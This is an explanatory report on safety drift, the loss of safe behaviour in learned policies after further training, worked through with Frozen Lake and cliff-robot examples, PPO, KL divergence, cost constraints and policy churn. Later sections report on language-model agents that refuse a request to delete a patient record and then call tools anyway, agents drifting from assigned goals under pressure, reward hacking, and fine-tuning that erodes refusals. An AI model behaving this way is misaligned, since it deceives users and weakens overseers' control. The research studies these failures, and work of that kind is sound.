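# Safety drift in learned policies: how updates erode safe behaviour and what is built to stop it

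## Policies, updates and safety limits

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists uses in games, robotics, data-centre cooling, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Developers often keep training a policy after it first works, because the task or the surroundings have changed. This further training can remove safe behaviour that the policy had before, a loss called safety drift.

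### A frozen lake

The Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* is a standard toy environment for testing learning programs. A player crosses a grid of 16 cells from the start (S) to the goal (G), over ice (F) and around holes (H):

```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

This report numbers cells by row and column from the top left, so the start is (1,1) and the goal is (4,4). The state is the player's cell, and the four actions are left, down, right and up. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0, including a move into a hole. An episode ends at the goal, in a hole, or after 100 moves. By default the ice is slippery, so the player moves in the intended direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. Slipping is off in the examples below unless stated otherwise.

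A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The probability of a whole path is therefore a product. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives it as the probability of the starting state multiplied, for every step, by the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. Training changes only the policy's probabilities.

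Training is meant to raise the expected return, which is the total reward averaged over all these paths, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The shortest crossing takes six moves, so with γ = 0.99 it returns 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. A crossing in twenty moves returns about 0.83. Falling into a hole returns 0, as does running out of time. A fall therefore lowers the expected return only by ending the chance of reaching the goal, and anyone who wants to avoid falls for their own sake has to specify that separately.

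### From parameters to probabilities

For a grid this small, a policy could be a table with one adjustable score for each action in each cell. The softmax formula, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives for this case, turns the scores z into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(z(s,b))

Larger problems need a neural network, which computes the scores from a description of the state. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) trains one on Frozen Lake. The network takes an encoding of the player's cell and the current task, passes it through two hidden layers of 64 units, and outputs four scores. It has more than 5,000 parameters, most of which are used to compute the scores for every cell on the lake. The symbol θ stands for all the parameters, and π_θ for the policy they produce.

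Cell (3,3) has a hole to its right. If the network's scores there are 0 for left, 2 for down, 1 for right and 0 for up, softmax gives down a probability of 0.61, right 0.22, and left and up 0.08 each. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every action keeps some probability, including the move into the hole, however small training makes it.

### One update

An update is any change to θ by further training. Policy-gradient methods make updates by climbing the slope of expected return. The training program runs the current policy for a batch of moves and records what happened. For each move it estimates the advantage Â, which is how much better the action did than the policy usually does from that state. Then it computes a direction,

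ĝ = average over the batch of [ Â_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

and shifts θ a small step along it. The gradient term ∇_θ log π_θ points towards parameters that make the recorded action more likely. A positive advantage moves θ that way, and a negative one moves it the opposite way.

Suppose the four scores at cell (3,3) are themselves the parameters, the step size is 1, and the player goes down with an advantage of 0.5. The score for down rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.61), about 0.2, and each other score falls by half its action's probability. The probability of down rises from 0.61 to 0.67, and that of right, the move into the hole, falls from 0.22 to 0.18. Nobody labelled the hole as dangerous; right became less likely because down had a positive advantage. If the player had gone right and the advantage had been positive, the same formula would have made the fall more likely.

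The exact version of the formula is the policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues published in 2000. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) restates it with each state weighted by how often the current policy visits it, so a cell the player never enters contributes nothing to ĝ.

Collecting a batch is expensive, so it is tempting to take many steps on the same one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, reported that this often produces "destructively large policy updates", and proposed PPO (proximal policy optimization) as a cure. PPO tracks the ratio r between an action's probability under the new policy and under the policy that collected the batch. For each move it maximises

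min( r · Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â )

where "clip" holds r inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2, raising a successful action's probability stops paying once it has grown by a fifth, so the 0.61 for down earns no further credit past 0.73. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best run 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or other restraint. One task, a running robot, pulled the second figure below zero.

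PPO removes the incentive for the policy to leave the range but does not forbid it. The range also moves with the policy, because each new batch comes from the latest policy and the ratio starts again from 1. If an action's probability starts at 1 per cent and grows by a fifth at every update, it passes 50 per cent after 22 updates. Developers also train language models with PPO, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes it as a constraint on how much the policy can change in a single update.

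### Measuring how far a policy has moved

A ratio compares two policies on one action. To compare them on all the actions in a state, researchers mostly use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ_a p(a) · ln( p(a) / q(a) )

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. Suppose a cell has two actions, one safe and one into a hole. If the old policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new policy gives them 0.5 each, then KL(old, new) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is about 0.37. KL(new, old) is about 0.51, so the order matters. By comparison, Schulman and colleagues found a KL divergence of about 0.02 between the policies before and after the first PPO iteration on a simulated hopping robot.

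KL divergence measures the size of a change in the policy but not its effect. If the probability of the safe action falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the divergence is only 0.0008, yet the fall is now the most probable action. If it drops from 0.99 to 0.70, the divergence is nearly four hundred times larger, but the safe action is still much more likely than the fall. In training, the divergence is also usually averaged over the states in the batch, so a large change in one rarely visited cell barely affects the average.

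### Labelling unsafe actions

A safety limit is a stated condition that a policy's behaviour must meet. One way to write such a limit is to label actions. Anisimov and colleagues set U(s,a) = 1 if taking action a in state s has any chance of leading to an unsafe state on the next step, and U(s,a) = 0 otherwise. An engineer can often supply these labels without fully knowing how the environment works. For example, they can label a move towards an adjacent hole as unsafe.

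A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions has the label 1. The player can move from 11 of the lake's cells, and 8 of these are safety-critical. The other three, (1,1), (1,3) and (4,3), are not next to a hole. Every safety-critical cell also has a safe action, so a player who avoids actions labelled 1 never falls.

On slippery ice, a sideways slip can end in a hole, so in most safety-critical cells the only action still labelled 0 is the one pointing straight away from the hole. Cell (2,3) lies between two holes and has no safe action, which breaks an assumption that Anisimov and colleagues need for their guarantees. The labels also cover only the next step. In cell (3,3), moving left is labelled 0, but with probability 1/3 the player slips up into (2,3), where every action risks a fall. For systems without randomness, *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) looks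 further ahead by scoring a state by the worst violation anywhere on the path that follows, under the policy that keeps this worst violation smallest.

### Greedy and sampled actions

A policy gives each action a probability, and a selection rule then chooses one. Greedy selection always takes the most probable action. Sampling draws an action at random according to the probabilities, as policy-gradient training does to explore. The two rules can differ in safety. Anisimov and colleagues describe a state with one safe action at probability 0.25 and four unsafe ones at 0.1875 each, where greedy selection is always safe but sampling is unsafe three times in four. Their definition of a safe policy requires only that the greedy action be safe in every safety-critical state, and their guarantees assume greedy selection.

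Even a well-trained policy can be safer when it always takes its most probable action than when it samples. The shortest route down the left side of the lake and along the third row passes through four safety-critical cells. If the policy gives the unsafe action a probability of 1 per cent in each, a greedy agent never falls, while one that samples falls on about 4 per cent of crossings. A claim that a policy is safe is therefore incomplete without a description of how the policy picks its actions.

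### Bounding expected cost

The other common way to write a limit is to give unsafe events a cost and bound the total. A constrained Markov decision process adds to the ordinary one a cost c(s,a) and a threshold d, and the policy must maximise expected return subject to

E[ Σ_t γ^t · c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

Wachi and colleagues call this one of the most popular of the seven formulations they compare, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so the same algorithms can estimate both. In the lake example, suppose a move into a hole has a cost of 1. A fall ends the episode, so without discounting the expected cost is the probability of falling, and d = 0.05 allows an average of five falls per hundred crossings. The sampled policy, which falls in 4 per cent of crossings, would meet this limit. Discounting loosens the limit, because at γ = 0.99 a fall on the fiftieth move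 adds only about 0.6 to the cost.

In many environments a violation does not end the episode, so one episode can contain several. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) assign a cost of 1 to every step on which a simulated running robot exceeds 3.2096 metres per second. The expected cost is then the expected number of violations, which is never less than the probability that any violation occurs. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to limit that probability. For an episode of T + 1 steps, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, the probability of any violation is then at most δ. This constraint can also reject policies whose probability of violation is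 below δ. With δ = 0.01, it would reject a policy that has ten violations in one run out of 500 and none in the rest, because the expected count is 0.02, even though only 0.2 per cent of runs contain a violation.

Coursey and colleagues call a limit soft when it has to hold only on average, and hard when the policy must never break it. A bound on expected cost is soft because, as Li and colleagues point out, even the best policy that satisfies it can violate safety on individual runs. The unsafe-action label supports a hard limit, because a single action labelled unsafe breaks it. A policy trained to meet a hard limit may still break it. Li and colleagues pursue a hard limit, but their method learns from data which actions are safe, so they test the finished policy by experiment and do not claim a guarantee.

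Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on something else. Coursey and colleagues count an earlier task as forgotten once the policy's expected return on it falls more than a chosen tolerance below that of the best policy from the time of that task.

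## What safety drift is and what it is not

Safety drift occurs when a policy meets a safety limit, but further training produces a policy that breaks the same limit in the same environment, under the same rule for selecting actions. Only the parameters differ between the tests before and after the further training, so the updates must have caused the failure unless it happened by chance.

Anisimov and colleagues ran this comparison on Frozen Lake. They trained a player on one lake (the source task), continued training on a second lake with holes in other places (the new task), and then tested the updated policy on the first lake again. For language models, the limit usually concerns harmful requests that the model should refuse. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) measures drift as how much fine-tuning lowers a model's refusal rate, averaged over seven sets of test prompts. *Safety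 Drift in Human-Centered Coding Agents* uses the term in the same way for programs that write software. Tuning such an agent to one organisation's code can bring back unsafe behaviour even as the agent stays equally useful or becomes more useful.

### Three measures

The critical-state safety rate is the share of safety-critical states in which the policy selects a safe action. The trajectory safety rate is the share of episodes that contain no unsafe action. When the limit is a bound d on expected cost, the measure of drift is the change in that cost from the old policy to the new one. Drift has occurred if the cost was at or below d before the updates and is above d afterwards. A rise from 0.01 to 0.04 under a bound of 0.05 is a warning, but the policy still meets its limit.

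These measures can disagree about the same policy. Suppose a task has 20 safety-critical states, and an update leaves the policy with an unsafe action in one of them. If an unsafe action costs 1 and ends the episode, the results depend on how many routes pass through the faulty state:

| Routes through the faulty state | Critical-state safety rate | Trajectory safety rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
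| All | 95% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 30% | 95% | 70% | 0.3 |
| None | 95% | 100% | 0 |

When no route reaches the faulty state, every trajectory is safe until somebody moves the starting point.

Anisimov and colleagues found that either rate could be higher than the other. After unrestricted training on the second lake, their policies had an average critical-state rate of 0.88 on the first lake but a trajectory rate of 0.10. The first lake has eight safety-critical cells, and the critical-state rate was the same in all ten runs. This fits one faulty cell per run, with the player's path reaching it in nine of the ten. In *Poisoned Apple*, a grid game in which the player collects good apples and must avoid poisoned ones, the critical-state rate was 0.93 and the trajectory rate was 1.00, because the faulty states were not on the paths the policies took.

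Anisimov and colleagues describe the trajectory rate as a share of episodes, but their formula averages over visited states. A six-move path with one unsafe move would score 0 by the description and 5/6 by the formula. Their published means and spreads fit the description.

A critical-state rate of 1 implies a trajectory rate of 1 from any safe starting cell, provided the player acts greedily and the labels are right. The reverse does not hold, so the critical-state rate is the stronger measure. But it requires a complete list of critical states. A program can generate that list for a small grid, but nobody can write one for a language model, whose states include every text it might receive. Researchers therefore test a sample of prompts, and the result depends heavily on which sample they choose. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on medical data and found that it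 refused 79.5 per cent of the requests in one standard collection, HarmBench, and 22.1 per cent in another, AdvBench.

An average can also miss the limit that matters most in a particular job. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. But on prompts designed to elicit unlawful discrimination, the share of answers that justified a decision by sex, religion or a similar attribute rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent. Seth and colleagues also describe a collapse in refusals on these prompts, but the rate before fine-tuning was only 8.3 per cent. The model had never complied with a fair-lending limit, so the strict definition does not count the worsening of this already bad policy as drift.

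Expected cost and the share of unsafe trajectories can move in opposite directions when one trajectory can contain several violations. If 10 trajectories in 100 contain ten violations each and the rest contain none, the expected cost is 1 violation per trajectory, and 10 per cent of trajectories are unsafe. If an update changes this to 40 trajectories with one violation each, the expected cost falls to 0.4, but the share of unsafe trajectories rises to 40 per cent.

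### Failures that resemble drift

When a new policy falls into holes while exploring the lake, the falls are not drift, because the policy never met the limit. Published figures do not always separate these early mistakes from drift. Coursey and colleagues' main safety figure is the total cost incurred during training, which includes both. Their separate measure of forgetting ignores cost. To isolate drift, a tester has to stop training and run the frozen policy on the source task.

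A policy can fail without any update if its environment changes. When Anisimov and colleagues ran the policy from the first lake unchanged on the second, it never reached the goal. If it had fallen into a relocated hole, it would have failed to cope with the new lake without losing any ability it had on the old one.

The two causes are harder to separate when the task and the parameters change together. Coursey and colleagues trained a robot arm to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer, and then repeated the sequence. The arm had to avoid tipping a coffee mug throughout. With constrained policy optimization (CPO), an algorithm that tries to keep expected cost under a limit at each update, the cost jumped when the button task first replaced the faucet task. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets the limit, which had not changed. But the arm had not yet trained under that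 limit on the button task, so this first jump may only reflect unfamiliar movements. The cost jumped again when the button task returned after training on the drawer and the faucet. This second jump is better evidence of drift, provided the arm had learned to avoid tipping the mug by the end of its first round of training on the button task.

Loss of skill is also different from safety drift, and it can even make a policy safer. Coursey and colleagues point out that a robot that runs poorly usually stays below the speed limit. One method that replayed old experience during training earned a reward of 505, against 2,079 for ordinary PPO, and its total cost was 667 against 7,368. They attribute the low cost largely to slow running. On the lake, a player who walks in circles until time runs out stays safe. Some of the policies in Anisimov and colleagues' experiment seem to have done something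 similar. With a penalty on changing important parameters, six runs in ten stayed safe on the first lake, but only three reached the goal.

Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, tested whether drift in a language model is just general damage. They fine-tuned a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples. An automatic classifier flagged 5.2 per cent of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before the update and 17.9 per cent after it. The model's score on ordinary tasks also fell, from 6.32 to 5.89 out of 7, so damage was a plausible explanation. But random parameter changes as large as the real update moved the flagged share by no more than 0.3 points, while a quarter of the real update raised it by 4.0 points with no detectable fall in the task score. The direction of the update evidently mattered, not just its size. However, the 4.0-point rise was no longer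 statistically detectable after they subtracted the classifier's change on harmless prompts, which weakens the quarter-strength result.

Reward hacking involves a true reward function, which expresses what the designer wants, and a proxy, which the training program uses. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that, over all policies that may choose actions at random, a proxy can be unhackable only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Almost any proxy is therefore hackable in principle. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this alone does not determine whether the trained policy does any harm.

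A policy can hack its reward in its first training run, before it has any safe behaviour to lose. Drift can also occur without a faulty reward for the new task. On the second lake, the reward was 1 for reaching the goal, which is what the designers wanted there. The updated policies earned it every time but still became unsafe on the first lake. Reward hacking and drift overlap if the designers want safety on both lakes, because a reward that covers only the second is then an incomplete proxy for their aim.

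An agent's goals can also change without an update. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents that keep their skills in unfamiliar surroundings but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the problem by comparing training and test settings, with no further tuning in between. Work on "goal drift" in language-model agents also studies changes within a run. *Technical Report* (2025) placed agents in a simulated investment job and found that all of them drifted from their assigned goal under adversarial pressure, some far more than others. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent models drifted much less in a similar stock-trading simulation, except when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Conversely, a lake player who starts falling into holes after an update may still be heading for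 the same goal. Whether training can also shift an AI system's values is a separate question.

### Other meanings of the term

Several recent papers use "safety drift" for failures within a single episode. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, apply it to agents that refuse in words and then act anyway. They gave seven language models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and asked each to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in their text, but four of those six then called tools. In one recorded run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the database several times, and then tried to run code that would remove the record. The experiment shows that an agent can act after refusing, but it gives little idea of how often this happens, because each model ran only one episode on this task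 and the scoring counts any tool call as a failure, even one that only reads a file.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses the term for a series of steps that each look safe but together break a limit. For example, an agent reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary outside the company. In the paper's simulated tasks, all 100 runs on research and communication ended in a violation, compared with 4 of 90 on system administration. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes another process, in which an agent's growing context gradually dilutes the safety instructions it received at the start.

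In all these cases the parameters stay the same throughout the episode. Testing before and after an update could miss the problem, because the old and new policies may fail equally often. Finding it requires watching whole episodes.

"Constraint drift" has a similar meaning for groups of agents. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, define it as a safety constraint losing its practical force as agents pass work to one another. In one example, an agent summarises an instruction not to delete files outside one folder, and the next agent receives an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. The original rule was correct and no policy changed. The paper lists five ways this can happen: through memory, delegated authority, information flow, missing audit records and the pursuit of task success. The last is close to drift through updates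 because it includes training that treats a constraint as one more factor to trade off.

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) compares a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers, before and after fine-tuning. It defines "safety drift" as the average distance these activations move within a subspace associated with safety. Like KL divergence, this measures change rather than harm. Activations can move without altering any decision, so a large value is a reason to test the model's behaviour but isn't evidence that the model has broken a limit.

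### Hard cases

**A policy that was safe only by luck.** A policy can pass a test with zero violations and still have a violation rate above zero. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the rule of three, which says that after n trials with no harmful event, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the event's rate is 3/n. A hundred crossings without a fall are therefore compatible with a fall rate of 3 per cent. Suppose a policy falls 0 times in 100 crossings before an update and 3 times in 100 after it. These results are weak evidence of drift, because a policy with an unchanged fall rate of 1.5 per cent would have no falls in 22 per cent of 100-crossing tests and three or more in 19 per cent. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that ordinary testing is very inefficient at finding rare catastrophic failures and recommends searching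 for them deliberately.

More trials do not help if a policy looks safe only because its route misses a faulty state. A greedy player on ice that is not slippery takes the same path every time, so a hundred crossings from one start provide no more information than one. A later update may then send the player through the faulty state. If the limit covers every safety-critical state, the policy never met the limit, and the update has exposed an old defect. If the limit covers only trajectories from the usual start, the policy did meet it before the update, and the update has caused drift. Both descriptions are accurate, so anyone claiming drift has to specify the limit.

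A guard, which checks the policy's actions from outside and replaces the unsafe ones, can hide safety drift. Suppose an update makes the player step towards the hole at cell (3,3) on every crossing, and a guard blocks the step each time. The player never falls and the combined system still meets its limit, but the policy has drifted. Anisimov and colleagues warn that such guards may mask forgetting. A tester can find the drift by running the policy in simulation with the guard off, or by counting interventions, which in this example rise from none to one per crossing. The drift matters as soon as the guard fails or somebody reuses the policy without it.

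**A limit that changes between updates.** Suppose a policy falls on 1 per cent of crossings under a limit of 2 per cent. An update raises the rate to 4 per cent, and the developers relax the limit to 5 per cent. Each policy met the limit in force at the time, but the updated policy has drifted relative to the original limit. Tightening the limit can put a policy in violation even without an update. Testing both policies against both limits separates the effect of the update from the effect of the new limit. Coursey and colleagues' formal definition avoids the problem by attaching a limit to each task and requiring the current policy to keep meeting the limits of all earlier tasks.

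A limit can also move without anyone rewriting it. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) concerns a machine that adds its own commands to a pilot's. An earlier method calculated the permitted workload range from the system's actual state, so when a fault made the machine's commands grow steadily, the state shifted and so did the range. The paper proposes calculating the range from a baseline in which the pilot acts alone, which the fault cannot affect.

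Automatic classifiers create a similar problem for language models. Nikkumbh and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, their classifier also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless prompts, so it was probably reacting in part to the new style of answer. Three outside readers, all native speakers who did not know which model had written each answer, also found a rise in unsafe answers, but it was only about 40 to 75 per cent as large as the classifier's. A fourth reader, who was on the research team, found no rise. The drift in this model is probably real, but estimates of its size depend on who or what judges the answers.

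**A lower average with a worse worst case.** Suppose a running robot breaks its speed limit in 4 of every 100 runs, for one step each time. After an update it does so in only 1 of every 1,000 runs, but for 30 steps. The expected cost falls from 0.04 to 0.03 violations per run, and the share of safe trajectories rises from 96 to 99.9 per cent. The update counts as drift under a rule that no run may contain more than ten violations, but not under a bound on expected cost. If a long violation could destroy the robot, its operators need to put a per-run limit in writing before the update.

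The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes systems that keep learning while they serve users, so training and deployment become one process. No single version is then the obvious baseline. Comparing each version with the previous one can miss a large loss. If every update lowers the trajectory safety rate by 0.2 points and the developers tolerate a fall of 0.5 points, each update passes, but after fifty updates the rate is 10 points lower. Comparing each version with a saved copy of the original policy would show a fall larger than the tolerance at the third update.

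## Why updates change behaviour they were not aimed at

A neural network computes the score for every action in every state from the same parameters, so training it on some states also changes its behaviour in others. Researchers call this side effect interference. It can cause a policy to break a safety limit in a state that never occurs in the new task. If the policy were instead a table with a separate score for each action in each state, an update could change its behaviour only in the states that supplied the training data.

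### A cliff the robot never visits

Suppose a delivery robot can drive either at full speed or slowly. Two numbers describe its state: one is always 1, and the other is 1 beside a cliff and 0 everywhere else. The policy multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and turns the sum into the probability of full speed with the sigmoid function, which is softmax for two actions:

p = sigmoid(w · x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · x))

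After the source task, the weights are w = (0, −2). The first is a general weight that applies in every state, and the second is a cliff weight that applies only beside the cliff. On open ground, where x = (1, 0), the weighted sum is 0 and the robot drives at full speed half the time. Beside the cliff, where x = (1, 1), the sum is −2 and the robot drives at full speed 12 per cent of the time.

The new task takes place entirely on open ground, where full speed is harmless and gets parcels delivered sooner. After a full-speed move with advantage Â, a policy-gradient update adds

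step size · Â · (1 − p) · x

to the weights. The cliff number is 0 on open ground, so the cliff weight stays at −2 however long training lasts. The general weight rises. By the time it reaches 3, full speed has a probability of 95 per cent on open ground. Beside the cliff the sum is now 3 − 2 = 1, and the probability is 73 per cent. The robot has not been near the cliff, and nobody has changed the reward there.

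If the step size is 1 and every update follows a full-speed move with an advantage of 1, the numbers develop like this:

| Updates | General weight | Full speed on open ground | Full speed beside the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 62% | 18% |
| 8 | 2.05 | 89% | 51% |
| 21 | 3.01 | 95% | 73% |

The eighth update makes full speed the most probable action beside the cliff, although no single update raises its probability there by more than 7 percentage points.

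An update in state x changes the score in another state x̄ in proportion to x̄ · x. For open ground and the cliff this product is 1, because both descriptions include the number that is always 1. If the descriptions were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the product would be 0, and training in one place would not change the score in the other. Sharing a weight can also make the robot safer. If the new task had penalised full speed on open ground, the same general weight would have made the robot slower beside the cliff.

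Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive the matching rule for neural networks. To a first approximation, an update in state s changes the output in state s̄ by

step size · (∇f(s̄) · ∇f(s)) · (error signal at s)

where ∇f(s) lists how strongly each parameter affects the network's output in state s. Two states interfere when their outputs depend on the same parameters. A developer can compute the product for any two given states, but an update acts on all states at once, including those that nobody thought to check. Language models, which use the same parameters for every prompt, have the same problem.

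Interference is easy to follow in a policy with only two parameters. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which an agent walks right from home to an apple, then carries it back to the left. The policy goes right with probability sigmoid(w · o + b), where the observation o is −c on the way out and +c on the way back. The agent starts with parameters trained for the way back. The product of the gradients for the two directions is 1 − c², so when c is small, learning to go right on the way out also makes the agent more likely to go right on the way back. In the experiments, smaller values of c did lead to more forgetting, because the policy then relied mainly on the shared term b. Forgetting also increased with the distance to the apple, since an agent that seldom reaches the apple gets little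 practice at returning.

### How much one update changes

Deep Q-networks (DQNs) estimate the return of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single update changes the greedy action. They compared each network with a copy one update older, on states from the agent's stored experience in 15 Atari video games. In a standard DQN variant, the greedy action changed in about 9 per cent of states per update, although each update used only 32 recorded moves. A larger agent with a different design averaged about 6 per cent.

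Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, three of them inventors of DQN, how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in a tenth of all states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured figure was about one. Late in training, when scores had levelled off, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5 per cent of states. Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. By comparison, a classifier of handwritten digits changed its label for the average image about ten times before its training settled.

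To find the cause, they tested possible explanations one by one. Churn stayed high when they fixed the distribution of the training data, and when they replaced the network's moving targets with actual returns. It fell sharply when they trained only a linear function instead of the deep network. It also fell when they used a training rule that widens the gap in value between the best action and the others, which makes a small error less likely to change which action ranks first. They conclude that churn needs both noisy updates and a non-linear network in which each update can affect every state. Interference can still occur in a linear policy, as it does in the cliff robot's.

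Most of this churn does not lower the score. In Pong, the policy kept changing after its play was arguably optimal, because many situations have several equally good actions. Churn can also help, since a policy that keeps changing tries more actions. In many of the games, agents learned well with no other source of exploration, and performance often collapsed when Schaul and colleagues also removed the churn. Developers who care only about the score therefore have some reason not to reduce it.

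A safety limit can distinguish between actions that earn the same reward. If two routes across a kitchen take the same time but only one passes close to a hot pan, a robot may get the same reward for either route. Schaul and colleagues did not measure any safety limit, so the share of changes that would be dangerous is unknown. They also took their states from stored experience, so the measurements leave out places that the agent had not visited for a long time.

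They suspected that policies with smoothly changing probabilities would churn less than DQNs, but Tang and Berseth found clear churn in PPO too. They explain that PPO's clipping does not prevent churn because it applies only to the moves in the current batch, so probabilities in other states can still leave the permitted range. Suppose a PPO update on open ground raises the cliff robot's probability of full speed from 50 to 60 per cent, a relative increase of a fifth, which is exactly the limit of the range. Beside the cliff, the same update raises that probability from 12 to 17 per cent, a relative increase of more than two-fifths.

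### Attempts to reduce churn

Tang and Berseth's proposed method, CHAIN, draws a batch of stored states at each update, separate from the training batch. It adds a penalty to the training objective for the difference between the network's current outputs on those states and its outputs one update earlier. This reduced churn in every kind of agent they tested and usually improved learning. For example, when they made PPO's networks four times wider, the penalty raised a simulated four-legged robot's average return from about 3,000 to 4,900.

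This penalty has two weaknesses as a safety measure. The comparison batch comes from the agent's own experience, so it contains few dangerous states once the agent avoids them. The reference point for the comparison also shifts as the policy is updated, as it does with PPO's clipping range, so small changes in one direction can add up to a large one.

Churn also gets worse over a sequence of tasks. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, trace this to the gradients for different inputs, which become more alike as training moves from task to task. An update for one input then changes the outputs for many others. They adapted CHAIN to this setting, and it outperformed related methods in most of 24 environments. But they were studying plasticity, the ability to keep learning, and scored each agent on its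 current task, so an agent could score well even if it had lost all its caution on earlier tasks. *Mitigating Plasticity Loss through Architectural Design in Continual Learning* (2026) also addresses plasticity, but by changing the network itself. Each layer mixes a fixed path with a learned one, which puts an upper bound on churn.

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (Park, 2026) uses churn to set the training batch size rather than trying to suppress it. On ten Atari games, the share of states whose greedy action changed fell steadily as the agent improved, and the method enlarges the batch as that share falls. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) reports that few methods yet reduce variation during learning.

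### How small changes accumulate

The effect of many small changes depends largely on whether they point the same way. Suppose each update shifts the score of a risky action by 0.01 in some unvisited state. If the direction is random each time, the shifts partly cancel, and the score's typical distance from its starting value after n updates is 0.01 · √n. Moving the score by 2, the cliff robot's whole margin, would then take about 40,000 updates, compared with 200 if every shift points the same way. The cliff robot's shifts do point the same way, because the reward on open ground favours full speed at every update.

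Churn can also compound. Many agents train two networks together, a policy network and a value network that estimates the return of the policy's actions. Tang and Berseth describe a cycle between them, which they call the chain effect. An update to the value network changes its estimates for actions outside the batch. The policy network then trains on these altered estimates, and its behaviour changes in further states. The value network uses the policy's new choices to compute its next targets, so the errors feed back into its own training. Tang and Berseth also studied a DQN, which has only a value network, in a simplified version of the game Breakout. They found that churn accumulated as the number of updates grew, causing more greedy actions to change.

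Experience limits these unintended changes in states the agent keeps visiting. In the lake game, an agent that starts walking into the edge of the grid takes longer to reach the goal, earns less reward, and soon unlearns the habit. An error in a state the agent doesn't visit has no effect on its reward, so the error can grow until the agent happens to go there.

### Why safe behaviour is especially exposed

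Skills that an agent uses every day keep appearing in its training data, but once it learns to avoid a danger, it stops recording what the danger does. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting loop, in which the agent can forget the danger, run into it again and have to relearn to avoid it.

A DQN can repeatedly forget and relearn a danger because it trains on a replay buffer, a store of its past moves. Suppose the buffer holds the latest million moves, and an untrained agent falls off a cliff once every thousand moves. The buffer then contains about a thousand falls, and the agent learns to stay away from the edge. Each new move replaces the oldest one, so after a million safe moves the buffer contains no falls. Further updates change the network's estimates near the edge, with no examples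 of falls to correct them, until the agent falls again and relearns to avoid it.

Keeping every move in the buffer weakens the effect but does not remove it. After 99 million safe moves, a thousand old falls would make up about one move in 100,000, and a DQN that samples 32 moves per update would sample a fall about once in 3,000 updates. A larger penalty for falling does not break the loop either, because the penalty affects training only through recorded falls. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO are at least as vulnerable, since they discard each batch after using it.

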